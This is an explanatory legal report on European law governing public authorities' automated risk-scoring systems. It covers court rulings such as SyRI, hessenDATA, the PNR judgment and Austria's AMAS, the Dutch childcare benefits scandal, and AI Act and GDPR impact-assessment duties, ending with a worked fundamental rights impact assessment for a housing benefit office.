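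Part of this probably happened because the threshold was too low, which the city could have fixed by raising it. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. With so few applications, each group contained a limited number of wrongly flagged people, so some of the reversal may have been chance.

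Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found such bias very hard to justify. The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women. He thought no correction could make it legitimate to judge people by predictions from past data. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city went back to caseworkers its own analysis had found biased. Both criticisms seem fair. The pilot shows that a bias test before launch is not enough, though not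 that every such model must fail. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts similarly argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can really be established only after it has happened.

The deletion rule in Article 4a can therefore make later bias harder to detect. If Amsterdam had deleted its nationality data as soon as the corrected model passed its tests, it could not have seen the bias reverse. An agency could argue that a bias is not "corrected" until the model has proved fair in use, but it would then hold sensitive data for longer. Article 4a is also limited to bias connected with AI systems, so an agency would probably need another legal basis to test its caseworkers for ethnic bias when no AI is involved.

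### Is there any official guidance?

The Commission and the EDPB are writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, but publication has slipped repeatedly. In November 2025 the EDPS expected them in early 2026 (Andrews, *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*). In March 2026 an EU official promised a draft for consultation "in the coming months" and said the work would not wait for the pending amendments (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). By June the draft was still expected soon, with a final text possible by the end of the year. As of early December 2026, no draft appears to be public.

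Roccia reports in *A view from Brussels* that the guidelines will cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. Gintarė Pažereckaitė, an EDPB legal officer, indicated that meeting the AI Act's transparency requirements could help an organisation show that it complies with the GDPR. Bias detection came up as one of the harder subjects. Until the guidelines appear, each agency must decide for itself whether an outside auditor counts as another party under Article 4a, and how long after launch it may keep the data it needs to check for bias.

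## What have courts required when public authorities automate decisions?

Since 2019, judges have had to decide disputes over software that flags benefit fraud, searches police files, screens air passengers, sorts the unemployed and assigns teachers to schools, without waiting for official guidance. They mostly objected to loosely written laws, to criteria that nobody outside the authority could check, and to human review that might be a formality. None of the highest courts involved held that an authority must do such work by hand.

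### Why did the Dutch fraud detection system SyRI fail?

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, let Dutch authorities link their databases to find people who might be committing benefit, allowance or tax fraud. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax administration, asked the social affairs minister to run a project, in practice always in a so-called problem district. A processing agency replaced names with codes, linked the files and compared them with a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer ones, and anyone above a cut-off became a potential hit. Analysts at the labour inspectorate then reviewed the decoded data, discarded the hits they considered mistaken and issued "risk reports" marking the others as worth investigating.

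Officials gave only a few examples of warning signs, such as two people claiming benefits at different addresses while apparently living together, or someone registering several vehicles and renting several lock-up garages within a short time. Before SyRI had its own law, an earlier project used water consumption in 65 municipalities to check where people really lived.

Privacy groups and a lawyers' human rights committee sued the State, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. They relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights because Dutch courts may set aside a statute that conflicts with a treaty but may not test it against the Dutch constitution. Article 8(2) allows the state to interfere with private life on much the same conditions as Article 52(1) of the Charter. The Hague District Court considered each condition in turn in *SyRI legislation in breach of European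 Convention on Human Rights* (2020).

| Step | Finding on SyRI |
|---|---|
| Does the system interfere with private life? | Yes; nobody disputed it |
| Is the legal basis accessible and foreseeable? | Left open |
| Does it serve a legitimate aim? | Yes, the country's economic well-being; nobody disputed it |
| Is there a pressing social need? | Yes, because fraud causes large losses |
| Is there a fair balance between the aim and the intrusion? | No, because the law contained too few safeguards |

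To show a social need for SyRI, the State cited €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants objected that SyRI projects had produced no results. The judges said a state does not have to prove in advance that such an instrument works, a lenient standard for a system that searches the records of whole neighbourhoods.

An authority can also lose because its measure was not necessary, as happened in a German migration case. Germany's asylum office used software to read the phones of asylum seekers who had no passport and to report on their likely origin, using data such as the languages of their messages and the country codes of their contacts. In February 2023 the Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig ruled in favour of an Afghan woman whose phone the office had read when she registered. The court held that the office should first have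 tried milder means, such as examining the other documents she had brought or asking her more questions.

The Hague District Court found that SyRI failed the balancing test, mainly because of secrecy. The State would not disclose the risk model, arguing that people who knew the indicators would adapt their behaviour. It said SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but the judges could not check this. The law also did not require anyone to tell people that a risk report about them existed. The authorities announced each project in the Government Gazette, but people had to ask to see the register of reports. The court found it hard to see how they could defend themselves. People whom the model had cleared were also affected, because they could not find out whether the State had used their data on proper grounds.

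The judges also worried about discrimination. Because SyRI used so much data and its projects ran only in poor districts, it might link fraud to low income or an immigrant background. The judges found that nobody could tell whether it had. Analysts checked for mistaken hits, but this did not reassure the judges because the way the analysts made their selection was also secret.

Another weakness was that no independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it began. The law listed 17 categories of data, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them. Each participating body decided whether its own files were necessary, but none had to judge the effect of combining them. The steering group that advised the minister consisted largely of bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

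The court ruled that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect for the claimant organisations and the people whose interests they represent. It refused to order the State to disclose the risk models or destroy the data it had collected, and it left in place the more general power to share data to combat fraud. The government did not appeal, so no higher court has tested the reasoning. The judgment leaves the legislature considerable discretion, because the judges accepted that risk profiles can be lawful and suggested that other safeguards might make up for a secret model.

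### How precisely must the law limit the software?

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis platform from the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. It combined three police databases with phone traffic records, data from seized phones and messages between police officers. About 2,100 people had access and used it in some 14,000 cases a year. Hesse wrote a law for the platform in 2018. Hamburg copied most of that law the following year but had not yet used the power it granted.

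Eleven people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. They invoked the right to informational self-determination, a right to control information about oneself that the court derives from the German constitution's guarantees of personality and dignity. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the court held that the analysis is a separate interference with this right and needs its own justification, even though the police already held most of the data lawfully. The court reasoned that combining old records can produce new knowledge about a person, sometimes close to a full profile.

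How strong that justification must be depends on the data and the method. The judgment contains a long list of factors, of which these are some:

| Less serious | More serious |
|---|---|
| Data about suspects and their close contacts | Data about anyone who appears in police files |
| Files that officers add by hand for each case | A platform connected to the internet |
| A search for a known person, with few preset steps | An open search for statistical anomalies |
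| Results that identify dangerous places | Results that rate how dangerous a person is |
| Access for a few people for defined purposes | Broad access for many purposes |

The police can justify a serious interference only by an identifiable danger to something as important as life, limb or liberty. A lesser threat may justify a less serious interference. If the software reveals no more than officers could realistically have found by slow manual work, it may be enough that they respect the purposes for which they collected the data.

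The Hesse and Hamburg laws on automated data analysis by police set almost no limits on data or methods, so the strictest standard applied. They failed it because they let the police analyse data to prevent serious crimes in general, with no identifiable danger. Hesse's police said they always started from a committed or suspected crime, and much of the technology that the laws permitted did not exist yet. But the two governments could not defend the laws by pointing to current practice. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's own summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), judges must look at what a law allows, including uses that only become possible later.

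The court declared Hamburg's provision void. Hesse could keep using its own until the end of September 2023 at the latest, but only if the police suspected that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime and expected similar crimes that would endanger lives or the state. The police had to explain this in writing each time, and could not use data from bugged homes, phone taps or undercover agents.

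The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. The court did not decide whether the laws had adequate safeguards for AI, or whether people could find out about a search and challenge it, because the complainants had not argued these points fully enough. It also left in place a separate power to analyse data to avert a danger, which Hesse had been using in about 2,000 cases a year.

The judgment concerns police work under German law, so it does not bind a benefits office in another country. A claimant there could still use its main idea to argue that the office must justify what it learns by combining tax returns with a housing register, even if it holds both lawfully.

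### What must people do after the software finds a match?

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking data on passengers who fly into or out of the EU to a special unit in each member state. The unit compares the data with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", such as combinations of route, payment and luggage, to pick out people whom the authorities should check for links to terrorism or serious crime. Belgium also applied the system to flights within the EU and to other forms of transport.

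In July 2017, Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the national law. Belgian law lets associations bring such a challenge without finding an affected passenger, according to *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation*. The same article reports that the Constitutional Court then put ten questions to the Court of Justice. The main one was whether the directive complied with the rights to private life and data protection in Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter.

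The Court of Justice applied Article 52(1) in its June 2022 ruling. It found the interference serious because the system covers practically every air passenger, suspected or not. But the interference left the essence of the rights intact, because booking data reveals only some aspects of a person's life and the directive forbids processing sensitive data such as religion or health. The court also found that fighting terrorism and serious crime was clearly an aim of general interest.

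The difficult question was whether the system worked well enough to serve that aim. Commission figures showed that at least five out of six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be false matches when staff reviewed them individually. The Court accepted this error rate because the directive requires a person to check every match before the police act on it. On this reasoning, the legality of the whole system depends on the reviewers, so the Court went on to set out what they must do.

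Member states must lay down clear and precise rules for human review. Staff need objective, non-discriminatory criteria for deciding whether a match points to someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff must also keep records so that data protection officers and courts can check their work. If the reviewer disagrees with the automated result, the police should, where appropriate, prefer the reviewer's conclusion. No authority may rely on the automated result alone to make a decision that harms someone.

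The judges also required the software's criteria to be specific and proportionate, and to take account of facts that point away from suspicion as well as facts that point towards it. The criteria may not come from a self-learning system that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review", a passage quoted in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment. One reason is that criteria that change by themselves are not pre-determined, as the directive requires. The other is that, under Article 47 of the Charter, passengers must be able to challenge a match effectively in court, which they cannot do if nobody can understand why the program produced it.

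The reach of this limit is unclear. Many machine-learning models do not change in use, because analysts freeze them after training and testing until the next version. Such a model does not obviously fall within the Court's wording, although it may be just as hard to explain. The textual reason applies only where a law requires pre-determined criteria, but the reason based on Article 47 could also apply to a benefits office.

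The Court of Justice of the EU upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) allows a state to apply it to flights within the EU only if the state faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. The Belgian Constitutional Court annulled parts of the national law in October 2023.

### Is it enough that an adviser has the final say?

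Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a system called AMAS to estimate how likely each jobseeker was to find work. The estimate used age group, sex, nationality (by group of countries), education, health problems, care duties, occupation, previous career, the regional labour market and how long the AMS had been handling the case. It did not include motivation, debts, addiction or housing. Jobseekers fell into three groups, with high, medium or low chances, and the group affected which support they could get. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* (2025) reports that those in the lowest group could use most programmes but not expensive specialist training.

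The AMS planned to make AMAS compulsory for its advisers from January 2021. In August 2020, the data protection authority banned the system from that date unless the AMS could find a suitable legal basis by then. Internal rules gave advisers the final decision, but the authority doubted that this would have much effect, because consultations had become shorter and advisers might simply accept the score. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020, relying on the advisers' formal role, and the authority appealed.

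The highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, waited for the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment, under which a decisive score can itself be an automated decision. Two weeks later, in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), it sent the case back. An adviser's final say does not take a system outside Article 22 of the GDPR, because the bank in SCHUFA also had the final say. Training might show that advisers did not accept scores unthinkingly, but the score could still have been decisive. The lower court had to find out what else advisers considered and how much weight those factors carried.

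The employment service won on another point. The data protection authority had argued that profiling needs a law that expressly mentions it. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that for ordinary processing under the GDPR, even of health data, it was enough that the statute clearly described the service's task and listed the data it could use. The service would need a rule that permitted automated decisions and contained safeguards only if AMAS itself counted as such a decision. The judges saw no such rule in the service's statute, so the system's legality depended largely on how advisers used the score.

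In September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the employment service. According to PPC Land, the court found that advisers interviewed every jobseeker before assessing their chances and were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score. Advisers could see an explanation of the score and ask a specialist in their office to check whether it was plausible. The software could not overwrite an adviser's correction. Managers could see how often advisers made corrections and step in if an adviser never made any, and an ombudsman in each office dealt with complaints.

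These are sensible safeguards, and an agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 could reasonably copy them. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to go along with an algorithm, and the court answered that nothing indicated advisers would do so despite their instructions. But because compulsory use had never begun, the court was largely predicting advisers' behaviour from the way the employment service had set up their work.

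The AMS had to delete all its AMAS data after the ban, and the project has ended, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a record kept by an EU agency, nonetheless describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use, and notes that the authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal. Five years of litigation settled how advisers must work with the system, but not whether it is fair to score jobseekers lower because of their age, sex or health, because the ban concerned the system's legal basis.

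### Can an authority rely on a formula it cannot explain?

Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, considered similar questions without starting from privacy. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign newly hired and transferring teachers to posts across the country. It sent some to provinces far from home, while lower-ranked colleagues got posts they had asked for. The ministry could not give them an understandable explanation.

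The teachers relied on the ordinary duties of Italian public administration to act impartially and openly and to give reasons. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State thought authorities should use algorithms where they suit the task, because they can process thousands of similar applications quickly and without favouritism. But it treated an algorithm as an administrative rule written in mathematical form. The authority must therefore be able to explain it in language that people and judges can understand, including who wrote it, how it makes decisions, what its priorities are and which data it uses. Nobody could do that for the teachers' algorithm, so the court found the assignments unlawful.

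In judgment 8472 of December 2019, the same court drew three principles from EU and international law. People have a right to know that an automated process exists and to get meaningful information about its logic. A human in the process must be able to check the automated decision and confirm or reject it. The authority must also prevent the algorithm from discriminating, for instance by correcting its inputs. The Council of State rejected a lower court's view that software could never replace an official's judgement in such a procedure, but still ruled for the teachers because the ministry's process remained incomprehensible. It also held that a software company's trade secrets could not override transparency, because a firm that supplies tools for public decisions accepts the transparency that comes with them.

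This reasoning suits cases where an authority applies rules to rank people for posts. If the formula has a mistake, anyone who can read it can show that a teacher with 60 points lost to one with 50. Spain's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2025, when it ordered the government to give a transparency group access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for discounted electricity. The reasoning suits a fraud score less well, because the weights come from patterns in past cases, and an office could publish every weight and still have no good reason to suspect a particular family.

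### Where do the rulings disagree?

The courts agree that automation needs a basis in law, that someone outside the authority must be able to check its criteria, and that human review must be able to change the outcome. They also want the affected person to get reasons she can contest. They differ, however, in ways that could decide a new case, such as the challenge to the French family benefits agency's risk score. The Conseil d'État does not appear to have ruled on that challenge as of early December 2026.

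One of these differences is how detailed the law must be. The German judges expect the legislature itself to restrict which data and methods a powerful police tool can use, leaving only details to the administration. Austria's highest administrative court accepted a general description of the employment service's task, at least for processing that does not amount to an automated decision. Both positions can be right, because searching the files of people whom the police do not suspect is more intrusive than assessing someone who has asked for help finding work. The French agency's case falls between the two, because its recipients came to it for support but it scores them to decide whom to investigate.

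The courts also differ over secrecy. In Italy the authority must be able to explain the whole formula. The judges in The Hague did not decide whether other safeguards could make up for keeping a model secret. The Court of Justice took a middle course for air passengers, who must be able to understand how the criteria and the software work so that they can decide whether to sue. The authority need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If a passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security prevents it. This compromise would probably appeal to a benefits agency that worries about people gaming its score, though it helps only people whose cases reach court.

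Since the French agency has published its current source code, it can no longer lose simply for hiding the model. The claimants will have to persuade the judges that the published criteria are themselves unlawful, and the earlier cases offer less support for that. The Hague judges did not decide whether there was discrimination, the Austrian courts were not asked to, and the Court of Justice set rules against discrimination without examining a particular set of criteria. The claimants' best argument may be that random checks would find enough fraud while being less intrusive. The German phone case supports the principle behind this argument. SyRI weakens the argument, because the judges accepted the need for that system without asking for proof that it worked.

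Courts also disagree about self-learning systems. The Court of Justice excluded them from passenger screening if they change their criteria without human intervention or review. The Federal Constitutional Court, which cited that judgment, would let the police use them if special procedural safeguards make up for the loss of scrutiny. In the SyRI case, the judges counted it against the law that it allowed for such methods, even though they assumed that the State was not using them.

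### Why did the courts not stop the childcare benefits scandal?

Dutch courts were willing to strike down a fraud detection law, but during the same years they made a scandal over childcare benefits worse. Dutch parents receive the benefit in advance and must later show what care they used and paid for. If a parent could not prove part of the costs, or had not paid her own small share, the tax administration reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. A missing signature or a few hundred euros in unpaid fees could leave a parent owing tens of thousands of euros. Officials often refused a payment plan to parents they considered deliberately at fault.

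From 2013 the tax administration used a risk model to choose which applications to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model was trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a score. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so parents without it were more likely to be checked. Staff manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications but were not told why the scores were high. They could ask a parent for more and more documents, but they could not explain what the problem was or see whether the parent's nationality had contributed to the score.

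The model was only one cause. Some of the worst treatment came from teams that investigated entire childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of all their customers, in effect treating every parent as a suspect because they suspected the agency. The national ombudsman criticised this practice in a 2017 report on 232 families who had used one such agency.

The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax administration had used nationality unlawfully in three ways. It had kept data on the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, although this was irrelevant to their benefits. It had used nationality as an indicator in the risk model, although officials deciding whether someone was entitled to the benefit needed to know only whether that person was a Dutch citizen or lawfully resident. It had also used nationality to look for organised fraud, so a suspicion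 about some people could lead officials to search for others from the same country. The authority called the processing discriminatory and fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021.

In April 2022 it imposed another fine, of €3.7 million, for a separate blacklist of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters. Many did not know they were on it and had no way to clear their names. The tax administration had stopped using nationality in the risk model more than three years before the first fine. The money also went from one part of the state to another, so the fines were probably not much of a deterrent.

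Parents had long challenged the repayment demands in court, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, read the childcare law as requiring full repayment even for a minor failing. It then held that officials could take the circumstances into account. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed the administrative courts as well as ministers, officials and parliament. The government resigned the following month. In 2021 the Council of State acknowledged that it had applied its strict interpretation for too long.

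The way the cases reached the judges was also part of the problem. Each parent disputed her own bill, and a judge deciding whether a mother paid her share of the fees in 2014 has no reason to ask how the tax administration selected her. The mother could not raise that question herself because nobody had told her that she had a score. The SyRI claimants were organisations with money for lawyers and time to study the system. They challenged the law behind it rather than an individual bill, so they could make the State defend the model as a whole. But even they sued only after the projects had started, and a court victory would have done little for a family that had already lost its home over a wrong fraud accusation.

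## What must a public authority do before it uses a high-risk AI system?

The Dutch parents could challenge their bills only after receiving them. EU law also requires authorities to examine a system before they use it. Suppose a city's housing benefit office wants to buy software that ranks recipients by fraud risk. For a new system, the office must take six steps.

| Step | Question for the office | Provision | Applies from |
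|---|---|---|---|
| Check the bans | Is the system illegal whatever the safeguards? | AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 |
| Classify the system | Is it high-risk? | AI Act, Article 6 and Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | What could our use of personal data do to people? | GDPR, Article 35 | May 2018 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) | Which rights could the system harm in our hands? | AI Act, Article 27 | 2 December 2027 |
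| Register | Can the public find out that we use it? | AI Act, Article 49 | In practice, 2 December 2027 |
| Inform people | Do the people we score know about it? | AI Act, Article 26(11); GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | 2 December 2027; May 2018 |

### Has the EU banned the system?

The ban on social scoring covers AI that evaluates or classifies people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Such scoring is illegal if it leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to what the person did, or applied in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

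The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans, which do not bind courts, apply this to household benefits. A welfare agency would break the ban if it estimated the likelihood of fraud from facts with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality or someone's behaviour on social media. The guidelines allow a score that uses lawfully collected data relevant to the benefit, so an office that uses only rent, income and household size has a good argument that its data does not come from unrelated settings. It could still break the ban by treating people disproportionately, for instance by visiting someone's home and freezing their payment because they had changed address three times.

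Article 5 also bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime if it relies solely on profiling or on personality traits. The recitals give examples of the facts such a system might use, including nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The ban does not cover a tool that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts directly linked to a crime, such as a forged rental contract.

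Benefit fraud is a crime in many countries, so a benefits office has to know what its software predicts. If the software predicts overpayments, many of which are honest mistakes, the ban on predicting crime from profiling alone probably does not apply. If it predicts deliberate fraud solely from a person's profile, the ban may well apply, even if a caseworker glances at the score afterwards, because that adds no facts.

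Schools are also banned from using AI to read pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and no authority may use AI to exploit people's poverty, age or disability in ways that cause significant harm.

The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* is a joint form from DPD en Xarxa, a network of Catalan data protection officers. Its opening page has the question about banned practices and another on whether a less intrusive method could produce the same results. Both questions have only yes and no boxes, so an office that ticks "no" should record its reasons elsewhere.

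### Is it high-risk?

Annex III covers a good deal of what public authorities do.

| Authority | High-risk uses include |
|---|---|
| Benefits agency | Assessing eligibility; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming benefits |
| School or university | Admitting students; marking their work; detecting cheating in tests |
| Emergency service | Classifying emergency calls; deciding which to answer first |
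| Police | Assessing the risk of offending, if not solely from a profile; judging the reliability of evidence |
| Immigration office | Assessing the risk a traveller poses; helping to examine asylum and visa applications |
| Court | Helping judges research facts and law and apply the law |
| Any authority, as an employer | Sorting job applications; deciding on promotion or dismissal |

The filter in Article 6(3) takes a system off this list only if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing decisions, and does one of four minor kinds of task. In a benefits office these could be:

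- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming letters by type;
- improving work that a person has finished, such as tidying the wording of a decision letter;
- comparing past decisions with the office's usual pattern, without changing any of them unless a person reviews them properly;
- preparing for an assessment, for example by translating a doctor's letter.

The filter never covers profiling, so a supplier of fraud scores cannot rely on it by describing the scoring as preparation for the caseworker's decision. The EU's rights agency, FRA (2025), recommends reading the filter narrowly.

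The provider decides whether the filter applies and must document its reasoning before it sells the system. It must also register the system in a public EU database. Under the AI Omnibus, the provider still has to state in that database which of the four kinds of task it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasoning. National authorities can ask for the full reasoning, and a city about to buy the system would be wise to require it in the contract.

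The Commission's guidelines on classification should have settled many borderline cases by now. They were due by 2 February 2026, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Commission published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). As of early December 2026, no final version appears to be public.

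### What does a DPIA add?

The office must carry out a DPIA whether or not the AI Act's duties have begun to apply, because the GDPR requires one when processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. One such case is systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In the DPIA, the office describes the processing and its purposes, assesses whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks, and sets out measures to address them.

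When the office carries out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), it must take advice from its data protection officer and, where appropriate, seek the views of the people whose data it uses. It may be able to skip the DPIA if lawmakers made a general impact assessment when they adopted the law that authorises the processing, but member states can still require one. Under the AI Act, the office must use the provider's instructions for its DPIA, since the provider knows things about the software that a housing department does not.

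If a high risk remains despite the office's measures, the office must consult the data protection authority before starting the processing. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice. It may extend this deadline by six weeks, and it can forbid the processing.

A DPIA in principle covers every right that the processing could harm, but in practice it tends to be reduced to data protection, according to Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor who has shaped much of the work on these assessments. In an advice note for the Commission's research department, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, he warned that assessors end up justifying decisions about other rights in data protection terms. For example, an office might record that it had "minimised" the data on single mothers and never consider whether it was treating them unfairly.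 FRA also found that organisations' assessments of high-risk AI did not systematically consider fundamental rights, and that awareness of the risks had grown only somewhat since its 2020 research.

### Who must do a FRIA, and what goes in it?

Article 27 is meant to fill that gap. It applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, such as a charity that runs social housing for a city. They must assess all high-risk uses in Annex III except those in critical infrastructure. Banks and insurers must do the same if they use AI to evaluate creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

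The assessment has six elements:

1. how the deployer will use the system in its own processes, in line with the system's intended purpose;
2. how long and how often it will use the system;
3. which people and groups the use is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking the provider's information into account;
5. how the deployer will carry out human oversight;
6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints.

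None of the six parts requires the authority to consider whether it needs the system at all, or whether the gain justifies the intrusion. An office could complete them all without comparing the software with random checks. It has to make that comparison in the DPIA, at least for the use of personal data, and a court would expect it under Article 52(1) of the Charter.

Some sources still describe stricter duties because the European Parliament's version of June 2023 went further. It would have required nearly all deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a FRIA, and most of them to involve representatives of the people affected. A deployer that could not find a plan to reduce the risks would have had to refrain from using the system, a rule that is not in the adopted article. Under the recitals, a deployer could consult the people affected where appropriate.

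The duty applies to the first use of a system, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. A city therefore doesn't have to start again for each district office, but a provider's assessment can't show how much time that city gives its caseworkers. The deployer must update the information if it considers any element to have changed.

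The public authority must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and submit the completed template. Article 27 does not require the market surveillance authority to approve the assessment or even reply. The Act's list of maximum fines for deployers covers breaches of their duties under Article 26 but not Article 27, so the penalty for skipping a FRIA depends on national law.

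The AI Omnibus made it easier to combine the two assessments. Under the original text, a FRIA would "complement" an existing DPIA. A deployer may now refer to the relevant parts of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. This saves time and is reasonable for the description of the system, but copying the risk analysis could bring back the narrow view that Mantelero criticised.

### What is in the Commission's draft template?

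On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to use. According to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), with questions to guide deployers through each element. The AI Office, the Commission's department for the AI Act, drafted it with input from FRA and plans to turn the final version into an online tool. Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027.

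The template comes with a draft explanatory notice that covers which deployers must carry out an assessment, when they must do it, and how their duty relates to the provider's obligations. The Commission is also recruiting deployers to try the template on one of their own systems, and took expressions of interest until 4 December. If too many applied, it may select them to balance sectors, sizes and countries. The trial matters because an agency that scores benefits and a bank that scores borrowers will have to use the same form.

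The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) had asked the Commission to consult the public on the template and to publish guidance on conducting FRIAs. It also wanted assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who does. The consultation and the explanatory notice partly meet the first two requests, but Article 27 itself sets no qualifications for assessors.

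### How should an authority rate the risks?

Under Article 27, an authority must identify "specific risks of harm", but the article gives no method for judging how serious they are. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), the May 2026 advice note for researchers applying for EU funding, provides one. The note "does not constitute official EU guidance", and no benefits office has to follow it. As Rijo notes, it cites only the original AI Act and does not mention the AI Omnibus. Its method is still useful, since the note describes it as aligned with the Act.

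The assessor takes each right separately and rates the risk to it as low, medium, high or very high. Four judgements go into the rating:

- how probable the harm is;
- how many of the people concerned it could reach;
- how grave it would be;
- how much effort it would take to overcome the harm and reverse its effects.

The assessor rates the likelihood of harm from its probability and reach, and its severity from its gravity and the effort needed to reverse it. The assessor then combines the two into an overall risk level for the right being assessed, chooses measures to reduce the risk, and rates it again.

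The method rates risks in words, while many risk assessments use numbers, and it does not average across rights. If a system poses a very high risk of discrimination and a low risk to ten other rights, the result is still a very high risk of discrimination. An average would hide that risk, and an assessor could lower the average further by adding rights that the system barely affects, such as academic freedom in a fraud check. The words are no more objective than numbers, though, and two honest assessors may disagree on whether an unnecessary home visit is of medium or high gravity.

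The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, released a free program on 7 October 2026 that turns a very similar method into a series of forms. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, lists six steps in which the user describes the system, selects the rights it affects, gives each right four ratings, adds measures, gets a recalculated risk, and exports a report. The program runs on the user's own computer and sends no data elsewhere, which helps an office that does not want to reveal its fraud indicators.

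Mantelero also led the working group behind the Catalan model, which explains the resemblance. Agreement between the two is therefore not independent evidence that the method works. They differ mainly in purpose. The advice note is for researchers and the ethics experts who review their proposals, and includes a checklist for those reviewers. The Catalan model is for organisations that must comply with Article 27, and includes four use cases (Catalan Data Protection Authority, 2025). APDCAT warns that the program's results depend on what the organisation enters.

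### A worked example

The housing benefit office pays 20,000 households, including 3,000 single-parent families. The supplier's software would rank all the households every three months and flag 400 for a check. These figures are invented.

**Process, period and people.** A caseworker reads each flagged file and decides whether to ask the household for documents. The office plans to use the software for two years. The people affected include recipients, their partners and their children. The office pays particular attention to single parents, disabled people and people who have trouble reading official letters.

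**Oversight.** A caseworker has 20 minutes for each file and can dismiss a flag without a manager's permission. Every quarter, a separate team compares the flags for different groups, and it can stop the software.

**Risks.** The office runs the software on past cases. Of the 400 households it flags, 100 had received too much money and 300 had not. Of those 300, 120 are single-parent families. The software wrongly flags 4% of all single-parent families and about 1% of other households. Most single parents in the city are women, so the difference may be indirect sex discrimination.

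| Right (Charter article) | Possible harm | Risk before measures | Main measures | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private life and data protection (7 and 8) | Staff read the bank statements of households that did nothing wrong | High | No request for bank statements without a written reason; deletion after the check | Medium |
| Rights of the child (24) | The office stops a payment by mistake and the family falls behind with the rent | High | Payments continue until a caseworker has heard the family and decided | Low |
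| Effective remedy (47) | A family cannot contest a suspicion it does not know about | High | A letter with reasons; a named contact for complaints | Low |
| Non-discrimination (21) | Single parents face far more needless checks than others | High | Retraining the model; comparing groups every quarter | High |

The office retrains the model, and the number of single-parent families among the 300 falls from 120 to 84. Single-parent families are still more than twice as likely as other households to be wrongly flagged. The supplier can't narrow the gap further without making the software much worse at finding overpayments.

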